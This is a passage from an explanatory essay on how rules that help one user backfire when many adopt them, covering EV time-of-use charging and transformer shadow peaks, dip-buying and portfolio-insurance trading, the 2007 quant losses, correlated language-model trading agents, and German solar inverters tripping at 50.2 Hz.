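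The advantage *g* doesn't fall as more cars follow the rule. The tariff sets the cheap price in advance, so each owner saves as much when every neighbour charges at the same hour as when none does. There is therefore no break-even share at which the rule stops saving owners money. Past some adoption share, however, the rule does harm, and the utility is the first to pay for replacing the transformer.

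When many devices move to the same cheap hours, they can create a new peak, known as a shadow peak. The diversity factor, which is the sum of the households' individual peak loads divided by the peak load of the group, shows how much this affects the size of the equipment needed. Rapson and Shaffer give the example of 24 households that each draw 2 kW for one hour a day and nothing otherwise. If each uses a different hour, the group never draws more than 2 kW, and the diversity factor is 48/2 = 24. If all of them use the same hour, the group draws 48 kW, and the factor is 48/48 = 1. Each household uses the same amount of electricity in both cases, but the transformer has to be 24 times as large in the second.

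Real households fall between these extremes. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a sizing formula adapted from work by Marcel Boiteux and Paul Stasi in 1964:

*q*<sub>T</sub> = Σ(*q̄*<sub>i</sub> + λ*K*<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>i</sub>).

The required capacity *q*<sub>T</sub> is a sum over all the households on the transformer. For household *i*, *q̄*<sub>i</sub> is the average peak demand, σ<sub>i</sub> is how much demand varies, and *K*<sub>i</sub> is how closely those changes coincide with the group's. λ is the planner's safety margin, unrelated to the arrival rate of computing jobs.

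Take ten identical households with *q̄* = 1 kW, σ = 2 kW and a safety margin of 2, and treat *K* as an ordinary correlation coefficient. If the households vary independently, *K* is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the transformer needs a capacity of about 23 kW. If they rise and fall in perfect step, *K* is 1 and it needs 50 kW. An electric car raises σ because its charger draws so much power. A shared cheap hour also raises *K*, because it gives every owner the same reason to start charging then.

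### The Alberta experiment

Bailey and colleagues studied how real owners respond in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada, with the local distribution company FortisAlberta and the charging-app company Optiwatt. They enrolled 202 electric cars, mostly in urban and suburban areas around Edmonton and Calgary, whose owners paid the same price for electricity at all hours. In July 2023, after three months of monitoring, they randomly assigned the cars to three groups.

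- The 70 cars in the time-of-use group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. This cut the variable part of the price by about 19%.
- The 70 cars in the managed group earned the same amount for all home charging, but Optiwatt could change the timing.
- The 62 cars in the control group earned nothing for charging and received no messages about it.

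Too few electric cars shared a real transformer for the researchers to measure crowding directly, so they simulated streets with higher adoption. They randomly grouped cars from the same treatment group into sets of ten and treated each set as ten neighbouring homes, with one car each, sharing a "virtual transformer". Each day, they assigned every virtual transformer a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW. After subtracting the typical electricity use of ten homes, this left room for one to three cars to charge at once. The researchers recorded a violation whenever the cars drew more than the remaining capacity, and measured its size in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

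As intended, cars in the time-of-use reward group charged 48% less in peak hours and 54% more in off-peak hours than they had on average before. But many of them started charging soon after 10 p.m., when the reward began. The table shows the average violation per transformer in each hour and the change the researchers attribute to each scheme.

| Average violation (kWh) | Time-of-use group | Managed group |
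|---|---|---|
| Peak hours, before | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Change in peak hours | −0.77 | −0.72 |
| Off-peak hours, before | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Change in off-peak hours | +0.96 | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |

In the time-of-use group, violations fell by 70% in peak hours and rose by 133% in off-peak hours. According to the paper's introduction, off-peak violations more than doubled compared with earlier peak periods, but the 133% in its results is relative to earlier off-peak hours. Adding the rise to the earlier off-peak average gives 1.68 kWh, so average violations in the new peak were about 53% higher than in the old one, not double.

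Peak and off-peak periods each covered twelve hours a day, so adding the two changes gives a rise in total violations of only about 10%. The reward mostly moved the overload to a different time and concentrated it. This still matters because the size of the equipment depends on the highest load. The average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer was 24% higher in the time-of-use group than in the control group. The cars didn't charge significantly more often or use significantly more energy, so the increase came from timing.

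The transformers were simulated, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about real ones. The researchers deliberately made tight capacities more common than loose ones, so the number of violations doesn't show how often a real transformer would be overloaded. A real transformer can also carry up to twice its rated load for a short time, though frequent overloading shortens its life. But the comparison of maximum demand doesn't depend on the capacities chosen, and a weaker form of the shadow peak appeared even when capacity was loose.

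Real neighbours may also be more alike than ten randomly grouped drivers, for example if they all commute to the same city. To test whether this affected the result, Bailey and colleagues regrouped the time-of-use and control cars by charging habits and other characteristics. The estimated rise in off-peak violations barely changed, at 0.98 kWh with one method and 0.93 kWh with another.

Shadow peaks could be larger elsewhere. In the experiment, the peak price was only 3.5 Canadian cents above the off-peak price, compared with 10 cents in British Columbia, 22 in Ontario and up to 50 in California. Among Optiwatt users in 14 US cities who said they were on time-of-use rates, charging was highest at midnight, when many of those rates drop to their lowest. In simulations by Bailey and colleagues, the gap in maximum demand between the time-of-use and control groups widened as the number of electric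 cars per transformer grew.

### The same peak on a larger scale

The ten-car transformers might make the problem look worse than it is, since a larger group usually has more varied habits. *Impact of Electric Vehicle customer response to Time-of-Use rates* (Jones, Vining and colleagues, 2022) simulated ten real feeders, the larger lines that supply many local transformers. It assumed that electric cars would make up 13% of US light-duty vehicles by 2030 and that nearly all of them would avoid the expensive hours from noon to 7 p.m.

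Compared with having no time-of-use pricing, the peak load on residential feeders was 20% higher when most charging took place at home and began as soon as prices fell, but 5% lower when the cars started at random times within the cheap period. One feeder reached about 120% of its line limit when the cars all started together. A network's size alone therefore doesn't protect it, because a common start time removes the variety that planners rely on.

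The harm also depends on which hours are cheap. Jones and colleagues tested four other schedules on that feeder, again with all the cars starting as soon as they could. Three of the schedules still pushed the feeder past the limit, but the one with cheap power from noon to 8 p.m. did not.

### Would drivers leave a crowded hour on their own?

Dokka, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Pricing and Electric Vehicle Charging Equilibria*, argue that herding into cheap hours should occur only while there are relatively few electric cars. They write that earlier predictions assumed drivers care only about price, but crowding can also leave each car with less power than requested. If that bothers drivers enough, some will pay more to charge at another time.

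In their simplest model, *x* is the fraction of the requested power that each car receives in the cheap period. A driver pays a price *p*<sub>N</sub> for that power and also bears a cost of α − β*x* for being left short. The alternative is to pay the higher price *p*<sub>D</sub> for full power in the expensive period. The driver switches when

*x* ≤ (α − *p*<sub>D</sub>)/(β − *p*<sub>N</sub>).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the cheap price is 0.2 and the expensive price is 0.3. Drivers then begin to leave when they receive two-thirds of the power they asked for. If the cheap period can supply 100 cars at full power, this doesn't happen until 150 try to charge, so the cheap period can be badly overcrowded even with this mechanism.

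A more basic difficulty is that crowding on a neighbourhood transformer may not leave the driver any worse off. The transformer usually keeps supplying full power but wears out faster, so *x* stays at 1 and the cheap hour remains the best choice. Dokka and colleagues' argument applies to a charging site or network that divides limited power among the cars. It doesn't contradict the Alberta results, because the virtual transformers never slowed anyone's charging.

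### Managed charging

Under managed charging, owners say when they need the car and how full the battery should be, and a central system decides when each car charges. In Alberta, Optiwatt's software rotated charging among the cars on each virtual transformer. If it couldn't charge every battery on time within the capacity limit, it let the cars exceed the limit.

This cut peak violations by 66% without creating a new peak at night. Summed over the whole day, the estimates give a reduction of about 47%. Average maximum demand was 17% lower than in the control group and 33% lower than in the time-of-use group. The total amount the managed cars charged in peak and off-peak hours didn't change significantly. The benefit came from preventing cars on the same transformer from charging at the same time, which lowers *K* in the sizing formula.

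Owners could override managed charging by pressing a "Charge Now" button and giving up that day's reward, but they did so in only 44 of 5,743 instances. However, 20 of the 70 managed cars left the experiment before it ended, compared with nine in the time-of-use group and three in the control group.

Software faults make it unclear why managed cars left. Tesla didn't support outside apps for most of the experiment, and its system blocked Optiwatt's repeated attempts to connect. Owners then had to reset their passwords in both systems, and the owners of nine managed cars never did. The fault affected the managed group most because its software had to contact the cars more often. Without those nine, 11 of 61 managed cars left, or 18%, which isn't statistically different from the 13% in the time-of-use group. But some of the nine owners may also have been dissatisfied, since an owner who liked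 the scheme might have reset the passwords.

To test how much the departures mattered, the researchers replaced every departed car's missing data with data from randomly chosen control cars. The managed group's reduction in peak violations shrank from 0.72 to 0.62 kWh, and its off-peak advantage over the time-of-use group barely changed. The departures therefore don't explain the technical result, though they leave open how many people would accept the scheme in ordinary use.

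Other evidence on acceptance is mixed. When the researchers later offered managed charging to the remaining control group, 34 of the 35 owners who replied accepted, and 28 were still enrolled six months later. But these owners had already volunteered for a charging study. Rapson and Shaffer describe a larger California trial by Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, which offered managed charging to every eligible owner in one region. Fewer than 7% joined, even for $40 a month. The software can't reschedule cars that aren't enrolled, so that is too few to protect a transformer reliably.

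Utilities may not push hard for enrolment either. Most US distribution utilities earn a regulated return on the equipment they install, so they have a reason to prefer a larger transformer. Rapson and Shaffer suggest that regulators may have to require managed charging for new high-powered home chargers where voluntary schemes attract too few people.

They also discuss demand charges, which bill a household for its highest rate of use in kilowatts and don't require anyone to enrol. In Belgium, a charge based on each household's highest 15 minutes in a month reduced maximum demand by roughly 1–3%, and peak demand by 6–7% on transformers with many electric cars. Such a charge encourages owners to charge their cars more slowly, which lowers σ in the sizing formula. But it gives them no reason to avoid the hour when their neighbours charge, so *K* can remain high.

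## Buying the dip: trading programs

Many trading programs "buy the dip", which means they buy a share after its price falls and sell it after the price recovers. This works only if falls tend to reverse and the program's own orders do not move the price much. A share price responds to orders, unlike an electricity tariff, which stays the same however many cars charge.

Price falls often reverse. An investor who needs to sell a large holding quickly has to accept a low price to attract enough buyers, and the price recovers afterwards. A dip buyer earns the difference by supplying liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price far. The second assumption is safe for one small program, just as assuming an empty side road was safe for one car.

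### How combined buying uses up the rebound

Suppose a share falls to $100, and past records show that it usually recovers to $101 by the next day. A program that buys $1 million worth expects to gain 1%, or $10,000. Now suppose that *n* programs of this size send their orders at the same moment, and that every 100 of them raise the price by 0.1% before the orders fill. Each program then gains about

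*g*(*n*) = 1 − *n*/1,000 percent.

With 100 programs, the gain is 0.9%. With 1,000, the price has already reached $101 when the orders fill, so no rebound is left. With 1,500, the programs pay $101.50 and lose about 0.5% when the price settles at $101. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the break-even number falls from 1,000 programs to 500.

The combined gain is largest at half the break-even number, as at the fork. Ignoring the cost of selling, that is 500 programs, which earn $2.5 million in total. A single firm running all the programs would stop there, but separate firms have a reason to keep adding programs until the gain is gone. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes more generally how, as the capital behind a strategy grows, its effect on prices lowers returns and limits how much money the strategy can support.

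Firms usually check such a rule with a backtest, which applies it to recorded prices. This is an extreme single-agent test, because recorded prices can't respond to the simulated orders. A backtest would show a 1% gain for any number of programs unless the tester subtracted an estimate of price impact. A good estimate would need to include orders from rivals whose plans the tester doesn't know. The Lucas critique is a similar argument about forecasting the effects of economic policy.

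### How real trading signals have faded

Academic publication gives many investors the same rule at about the same time. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with returns in the data each study had used, returns were 26% lower after those data ended and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had earned 10% a year in the original data would therefore have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%.

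The first drop can't come from readers of the published study. Some of the original patterns were probably accidents of the data, and McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that such accidents could explain. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published findings. McLean told Fortune (2012) that such trading moves prices closer to fundamental value, the value a company's future earnings would justify. In that case, other investors benefit from more accurate prices even as those who follow the signal lose their advantage.

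The signals also faded unevenly. An early version of the study found the steepest decline in large, easily traded shares. In the final version, returns stayed higher in shares that are hard to trade or carry a lot of company-specific risk. Crowding would produce this pattern, since investors can follow a signal more cheaply in some shares than in others.

A rule close to dip buying has faded even more. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a program that each day buys the previous day's losers and sells short the winners. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays if their price falls. The position in share *i* is

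*w*<sub>i</sub> = −(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>m</sub>)/*N*,

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the share's return the day before and *R*<sub>m</sub> is the average return of all *N* shares. If three shares return −3%, 0% and +3%, the program buys the first, ignores the second and sells short an equal amount of the third. A general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out, so the profit comes from losers catching up with winners.

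The average daily return in the simulation fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. The simulation ignores trading costs and price impact, so nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, but the decline is still informative. Khandani and Lo attribute it to more competition and capital in such strategies, better trading technology, changes in market structure and calmer markets. Their figures don't separate these causes.

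*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) uses a simulated market to isolate the effect of capital. Three groups trade one stock and one bond. Value investors buy when the stock costs less than they think it is worth, much as dip buyers do. Trend followers buy after rises and sell after falls, and noise traders act largely at random. The researchers fixed the noise traders' share of total wealth at 42% and divided the rest between the other two groups in different proportions. Each group's average return fell steadily as its own wealth rose. A group's share of wealth corresponds to the adoption share, but it measures money instead of the number of traders.

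Returns also became more volatile as trend followers grew richer. Total wealth was fixed, so value investors, who tend to steady the price, grew poorer at the same time. Both changes may have contributed to the volatility.

If traders could tell when a rule had become crowded, they might leave it before it did much harm. Scholl and colleagues show how hard that is. When they let each group reinvest its profits, the market tended on average towards a point where all three earned 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from buying the share and holding it. But chance gains and losses were so large that after 200 simulated years the groups' wealth was often still far from that point. The researchers estimate the time needed to confirm that one strategy is better than another as

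τ = (*s*/Δ*S*)² years.

Δ*S* is the difference between the strategies' Sharpe ratios (average return divided by volatility), and *s* is how many standard deviations of certainty the investor wants. For a difference of 0.1 and two standard deviations, the formula gives 400 years. A fund may therefore never learn from its own returns that a slight advantage has gone, whereas a commuter can find out within weeks that the side road has filled up.

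### Buying a fall and selling into one

Programs that buy when a price falls push it back up. This negative feedback makes the fall shallower and weakens the signal the programs were trading on. Programs that sell when the price falls create positive feedback, because their selling deepens the fall and can trigger more selling.

A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Let *s* be the fall that a piece of bad news would cause by itself. For every percentage point of the final fall *F*, dip buyers take back *b* points and automatic sellers add *c*. Then *F* = *s* − *bF* + *cF*, or

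*F* = *s*/(1 + *b* − *c*).

If *s* is 4%, dip buyers with *b* = 1 reduce the fall to 2%. Without dip buyers, sellers with *c* = 0.5 double it to 8%. With both, the fall is about 2.7%. As *c* approaches 1 + *b*, the fall grows without limit, though in a real market new buyers would appear at some price.

A market with weaker dip buyers (*b* = 0.5) and no automatic sellers would also fall by 2.7%. An observer who saw only the price couldn't distinguish it from the market with strong buyers and hidden sellers. But if the buyers run out of money, the market without automatic sellers falls by 4% and the other falls by 8%. A long record of small dips is therefore weak evidence that a market is safe.

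### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The best-known programs that sold as prices fell followed a strategy called portfolio insurance. David Ruder, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described how it worked (Ruder, 1988). When a portfolio lost a certain percentage of its value, the investor sold stock index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller if the market falls, and bought them back when the portfolio recovered. If the futures market was too congested, some plans sold shares instead. The strategy protects one pension fund as long as other investors will buy at close to the current price.

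The strategy grew quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New 'Program' Trading Alters Face of Market*, it covered pension funds with $30 billion in assets about a year before the crash. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by 22.6% in one day. Financial History (2018) reports that the firm insuring General Motors' pension portfolio made thirteen sales of 2 million shares each that day, worth almost $1.1 billion in total. The firm stopped selling at about 2 p.m., probably before it had met the strategy's requirements.

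The economist Sanford Grossman had circulated a warning two months earlier. *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) compared portfolio insurance with a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price. When many investors want protection, the price of puts rises, so everyone else can see how much selling a fall could set off. The higher price also discourages some buyers. If investors follow a selling rule instead of buying puts, others can't tell from prices how many of them there are. This remained the central argument of the journal version (Grossman, 1988).

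His model has three dates. On the first date, a fraction *f* of investors adopt portfolio insurance, but nobody else can observe *f*. Investors who profit from temporary price swings also decide then how much capital to keep available. On the second date, news arrives, the insured investors trade, and the price depends on both *f* and the available capital. On the third date, the price returns to its fundamental value.

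The stabilising investors would set aside more money if they knew a large swing was coming, since they would profit from it. Because they can't see *f*, they prepare for an average amount of selling. If *f* turns out to be high, much of their money is tied up in assets such as mortgages that they can't sell at short notice, and the price falls further than it needed to, even if every investor in the model is rational. In the calculation above, *c* is larger than they expected when they chose *b*.

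Grossman noted that some brokers already used a partial remedy called sunshine trading, in which they announced large orders in advance so that buyers could bring money to the market. He also thought that the price effects at the time were tiny compared with what they would be if half of all pension fund managers adopted such strategies. Adoption was probably well short of half when the crash came.

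How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse, both directly and because other institutions sold when they saw the insurers selling. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* likewise attributes some of the crash's speed to early losses that led to further rounds of selling.

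The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures markets, disagreed. The CFTC (1988) examined the theory that portfolio insurers depressed futures prices and that arbitrage then carried the fall into the stock market, prompting the insurers to sell more. It argued that such a cascade could at most cause a brief and limited gap between futures and share prices, as a result of a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth. The CFTC had an interest in defending the markets it oversaw, but its objection is reasonable. Portfolio insurers can deepen a fall that has other causes, and we can't tell from trading records alone how far prices would have fallen without the insurers.

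In *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (Grossman, 1988), Grossman later compared ten months of daily records and found that program trading wasn't systematically heavier on volatile days. This doesn't settle the matter either. Program trading means trading whole baskets of shares by computer, and much of it has nothing to do with portfolio insurance. The records also cover mostly ordinary days, so they are weak evidence about a rule that does its damage on rare days, when many followers have to sell and few buyers are ready.

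### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In 1987, the rule was to sell as prices fell. Twenty years later, funds whose models bought underpriced shares also ended up selling together. From 7 to 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer had some of the worst losses in their history. Press reports soon put losses for the month at 5% to 30%. These funds balanced the shares they bought with an equal amount sold short, which should have protected them from general market moves, and the market hardly moved on the first two days.

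Khandani and Lo's simulated program lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on those three days, or 6.85% in total. That loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the previous year's returns and assuming that daily returns are independent. The program gained 5.92% on 10 August and finished the week down only 0.43%.

The two economists think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps because losses on mortgage investments had left them short of cash. When they sold their shares and bought back others they had sold short, prices moved against every fund with a similar portfolio. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The dip-buying program bought shares that had just fallen, and they fell again the next day because the selling hadn't finished.

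Borrowing turned a temporary fall into a lasting loss. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $400 million of shares bought and $400 million sold short, a leverage ratio of 8 to 1. A 6.85% loss, measured against the $400 million on one side, costs it $27.4 million. Its remaining $72.6 million then supports positions of the same size, so its leverage rises to 11 to 1. If it can keep those positions until the 10th, it recovers $23.7 million and ends up about 4% down. If it instead sells enough on the 9th to return to 8 to 1, it recovers only $17.2 million and ends up about 10% down. Its sales also add to the losses of funds that hold the same shares.

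In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to examine the timing. They simulated portfolios based on well-known measures, such as the ratio of book value to market price, and found signs that funds had been unwinding such portfolios since July. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also seemed to withdraw capital. That week, dip-buying positions lost money if held briefly but did better if held longer, so the assumption that falls reverse was still true, but only for investors who could wait.

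Both papers rely on simulated portfolios because the funds' real positions were secret, and Khandani and Lo call their account tentative. Cliff Asness of AQR Capital Management, a fund manager who lived through the episode, reached a similar conclusion. According to Time, he blamed forced selling to reduce debt rather than bad stock picking, partly because the price moves were so large.

### Does calm invite borrowing?

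If dip buying makes a market calmer, the calm might encourage traders to borrow more, until one forced sale makes many of them sell together. The evidence for this is piecemeal. Khandani and Lo suggest that the growing capital in such strategies may help explain why US share prices became less volatile in the decade before 2007. That is plausible, because the programs bought what others were selling, but they didn't test it.

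The case for more borrowing is stronger. As the return on each dollar of positions shrinks, a fund has to borrow more to offer its investors the same return. The simulated program earned 1.38% a day in 1995 at 2 to 1 leverage, and would have needed about 21 to 1 to match that in 2007. No fund earned those simulated returns, but real funds faced the same kind of pressure, and Khandani and Lo list higher leverage among the likely reasons for the size of the losses. Lenders allow more borrowing when prices are calm. In research that Khandani and Lo summarise, Markus Brunnermeier argues that falling prices and higher volatility lead lenders to demand more collateral, which forces borrowers to sell.

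A comparison with 1998 also supports this explanation. That August, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and others trading bonds were caught in a spiral of forced sales, but the simulated share-trading program showed no sign of stress. By 2007, investors had put far more money into similar strategies, probably with more borrowing.

The link from calm to borrowing is still the weakest, since there is more direct evidence that thin profits led funds to borrow. Crowding can produce both calm and thin profits, so it is hard to tell which one led to the borrowing. The forced sale that started the losses also seems to have come from outside the stock market. Dip buying may have left the funds more exposed to such a sale, but nobody has shown that it caused one.

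### Soros and reflexivity

The investor George Soros has long argued that markets work through loops of this kind. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) sets out two principles. Fallibility means that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. Reflexivity means that these imperfect views can change the situation through people's actions. Thinking therefore has a cognitive function, understanding the world, and what he calls a manipulative function, changing it. When both operate at once, the facts people are trying to understand depend partly on what they think.

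Positive feedback drives people's views and reality apart until the gap becomes too large to sustain, while negative feedback brings them closer together. Soros explains a boom as a real trend combined with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of the houses used as collateral doesn't depend on it. Cheaper loans raise house prices, higher prices make the loans look safer, and lenders relax their standards. When the trend reverses, forced sales make the bust faster than the boom. A dip buyer who borrows because past dips were shallow could be making a similar mistake if other buyers' borrowing helped keep those dips shallow.

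After the 1987 crash, Soros applied the idea to trading rules in a newspaper article, *Brady Commission Should’ve Stressed Market Stability*. He described portfolio insurance as a trend-following device that upsets the balance between buyers and sellers, and argued that an illusion of liquidity can do harm by encouraging such behaviour.

Soros's strongest claim is that prices can change the fundamentals they are supposed to reflect. For example, a company whose shares are overpriced can issue new ones and improve its earnings per share, at least for a while. The one-day rebound doesn't require fundamentals to change, and neither do the losses of August 2007, when share prices mostly recovered before they could have affected companies much. Both involve feedback between traders and prices, which is only part of what Soros describes.

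Critics have told Soros that he is stating the obvious. He partly agrees, but replies that the idea matters because it contradicts basic assumptions in economics, especially that markets tend towards equilibrium and that people's errors are random. He thinks equilibrium is a rare extreme and that investors can all err in the same direction.

This reply doesn't answer all of the criticism. Standard economics can already describe harmful feedback, as Grossman did with ordinary investors who lacked one piece of information. Soros's boom-and-bust model also doesn't specify when a boom will end or how large it will become. He concedes that the theory is rudimentary and that the uncertainty he describes can't be quantified, and he offers his own trading record as evidence that the theory works. That record may show skill, but it doesn't test the theory against a rival explanation.

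Some economists see more in Soros's concept of reflexivity. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, considers the pair of feedback loops between thinking and events an important analytical contribution. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, argue that existing models represent mistakes, but not those whose probabilities nobody can know in advance. On this view, standard economics covers the feedback but not all of the ignorance that Soros says underlies it. The designer of a trading program may therefore be unable to list every way in which other programs could respond.

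### Trading agents built on language models

Soros also asked whether a computerised trading program is a "thinking participant" and left the question open, noting that language, emotions and culture set humans apart. Trading agents built on large language models now read the same news and commentary as human investors. If many agents run on the same model, or on similarly trained models, they may interpret a report in similar ways even when rival firms operate them.

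*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises several findings that language-model trading agents tend to act alike. Stock-price predictions from eight different language models tended to move together. In a simulated market, agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares in the same direction, and more capable models acted more alike. In a prediction market, ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

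The last figure implies that adding more forecasters would hardly help. If *n* forecasters make errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, they are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. With that correlation, even a thousand would be worth only about 1.5.

The effect on prices could be larger still. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell one share, and either choice is equally likely. If they decide independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 32 shares. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.68, the typical difference is about 826. Each trader is still as likely to buy as before, so a test of one agent wouldn't reveal the change, just as in the server experiment with common numbers. The figure of 826 is only an illustration, because forecasting errors and trading orders may not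 be equally correlated.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also feeds decisions measured from language models into a simulated market, to find how many agents acting alike it takes to cause a crash. It tests controls that market rules require but that none of the published designs it rated had included.

Some designs deliberately give agents a shared signal. Wang, Cao and Wei (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, simulated a Chinese stock market in which a language model interprets the news once for each type of investor. All agents of that type receive this interpretation, and each chooses its orders according to its own holdings, preferences and limits. This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large population, and a trading firm with many agents would have the same reason to do it. The agents could still place different orders, but a misreading of the news would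 reach every agent of that type at once.

Agents may react to the same public numbers even without a shared interpretation. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) found that in some models, reluctance to accept a loss depends on reference points such as the agent's purchase price and the share's all-time high. Unlike the purchase price, the all-time high is the same for every agent, so it could prompt many of them to act at the same time.

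Simulations can also exaggerate how alike such traders are. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, a simulated market that produced booms, busts and crashes with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its designers used the model to imitate known human habits, including herding, so the crashes aren't independent evidence that language models herd on their own.

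Apart from the prediction-market result, this evidence comes from simulated markets and predictions that researchers collected from models. It doesn't show that language-model agents have moved prices together on a real stock exchange. The closest real case is August 2007, when rival funds that had written their programs separately ended up holding many of the same shares.

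## Switching off when the grid is disturbed: solar inverters and data centres

Solar inverters and data centres disconnect from the grid as a precaution when the electricity supply looks abnormal. The rule works only if disconnecting barely affects the grid, which is true for one machine but not for thousands that detect the same disturbance and disconnect within seconds of each other.

### Grid frequency and the 50.2 Hz rule

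Europe's grid carries alternating current at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If they produce more, their generators speed up and the frequency rises, and if they produce less, it falls. The frequency is practically the same across the connected grid, from Portugal to Turkey, so every device on it receives the same signal at almost the same time.

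An inverter converts a solar panel's output into alternating current. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys writes that German rules introduced in 2005/2006 required all generators on the low-voltage network, including solar plants, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

The main reason for switching off was safety. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, explains that engineers had designed local networks to deliver electricity, not to receive it. If a fault cut a street off from the main grid, solar panels could keep its wires live and endanger people. An abnormal frequency is one sign that a street has been cut off. Switching off also made sense for the wider grid when the frequency was high, because a high frequency means there is too much power, and each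 generator that disconnects slightly reduces the excess.

Solar power was negligible in Germany at the time. By mid-2012, the country had about 31 GW of it, roughly 70% of which was connected to the low-voltage network.

### How a surplus becomes a shortage

Suppose the grid has a surplus of *S* gigawatts and inverters producing *D* gigawatts switch off together. The new balance is *S* − *D*. For a surplus of 2 GW, ignoring the grid's other reserves, this gives:

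| Solar output that leaves | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 GW | 1.9 GW surplus |
| 2 GW | Balanced |
| 4 GW | 2 GW shortage |
| 10 GW | 8 GW shortage |

The rule helps most when 2 GW of solar switches off, because that cancels the surplus. If 4 GW switches off, the grid has a shortage as large as the original surplus, and if more than that switches off, the grid is further out of balance than before. An engineer testing one inverter would not see this problem, because the inverter switches off at the right frequency in every row.

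ENTSO-E simulated a sudden loss of 2 GW of consumption at a time of low demand, with the grid's frequency already at 50.1 Hz. In the simulation, the frequency passes 50.2 Hz, and 6,253 MW of small generators switch off. Within seconds, the frequency falls through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, where other small generators have their own limits, and another 717 MW switches off. At 49.5 Hz, the grid loses a further 5,300–6,200 MW (the study's chart and text give different figures). The frequency then drops to about 49 Hz, where automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

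That simulation assumed Germany and Italy had already finished upgrading their older plants. ENTSO-E warned that until they did, the frequency could fall so fast on a sunny or windy day that the first round of cuts wouldn't prevent a collapse. The study used realistic but pessimistic conditions, worse than those on a typical day.

It also found that the grid could lose at most 4,500 MW at 50.2 Hz without triggering further disconnections. That is close to the 4 GW in the table, but partly by coincidence, because ENTSO-E's limit depends on the grid's reserves and on the frequency at which the next group of generators disconnects.

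### What the 9 GW and 14 GW figures count

Operators design the continental grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW of generation. This is the output of two nuclear reactors that would both be disconnected if the busbar linking them to the grid failed. Estimates of the German solar capacity at risk of switching off were several times larger, but they don't all measure the same thing.

The lower figure comes from a study by Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. Its summary, *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), recommends retrofitting about 315,000 low-voltage plants with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. This total includes only plants larger than 10 kW that started up after 1 September 2005, which leaves out small rooftop systems on family homes. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), nevertheless gives 9 GW as the capacity that would abruptly shut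 down.

The higher figure covers all the German solar capacity that would disconnect at 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) puts this at about 14 GW, and Döring gives the same figure as the worst case. The assessment mentions the 14 GW together with the plan to upgrade 315,000 plants, which suggests that the 9 GW is the part of that capacity the plan would fix.

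Both figures are for installed capacity, and panels rarely all produce at full capacity at once. ENTSO-E's later study treats 6 GW of installed capacity as about 4.5 GW of actual output at times of high generation. At the same ratio, 9 GW would produce about 6.8 GW and 14 GW about 10.5 GW. Even 6.8 GW is more than twice the loss the grid can absorb.

Later accounts, including Döring's, give the number of plants as about 400,000 rather than 315,000. The sources don't explain the difference, but the law that followed the 2011 recommendation also covered some larger plants built since 2001 and plants on the medium-voltage network.

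### Gradual response and staggered thresholds

The preferred fix was to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the German electrical engineering association, gives the range for this reduction as 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. As output falls, the surplus shrinks and the frequency stops rising, so the inverters make no further cuts.

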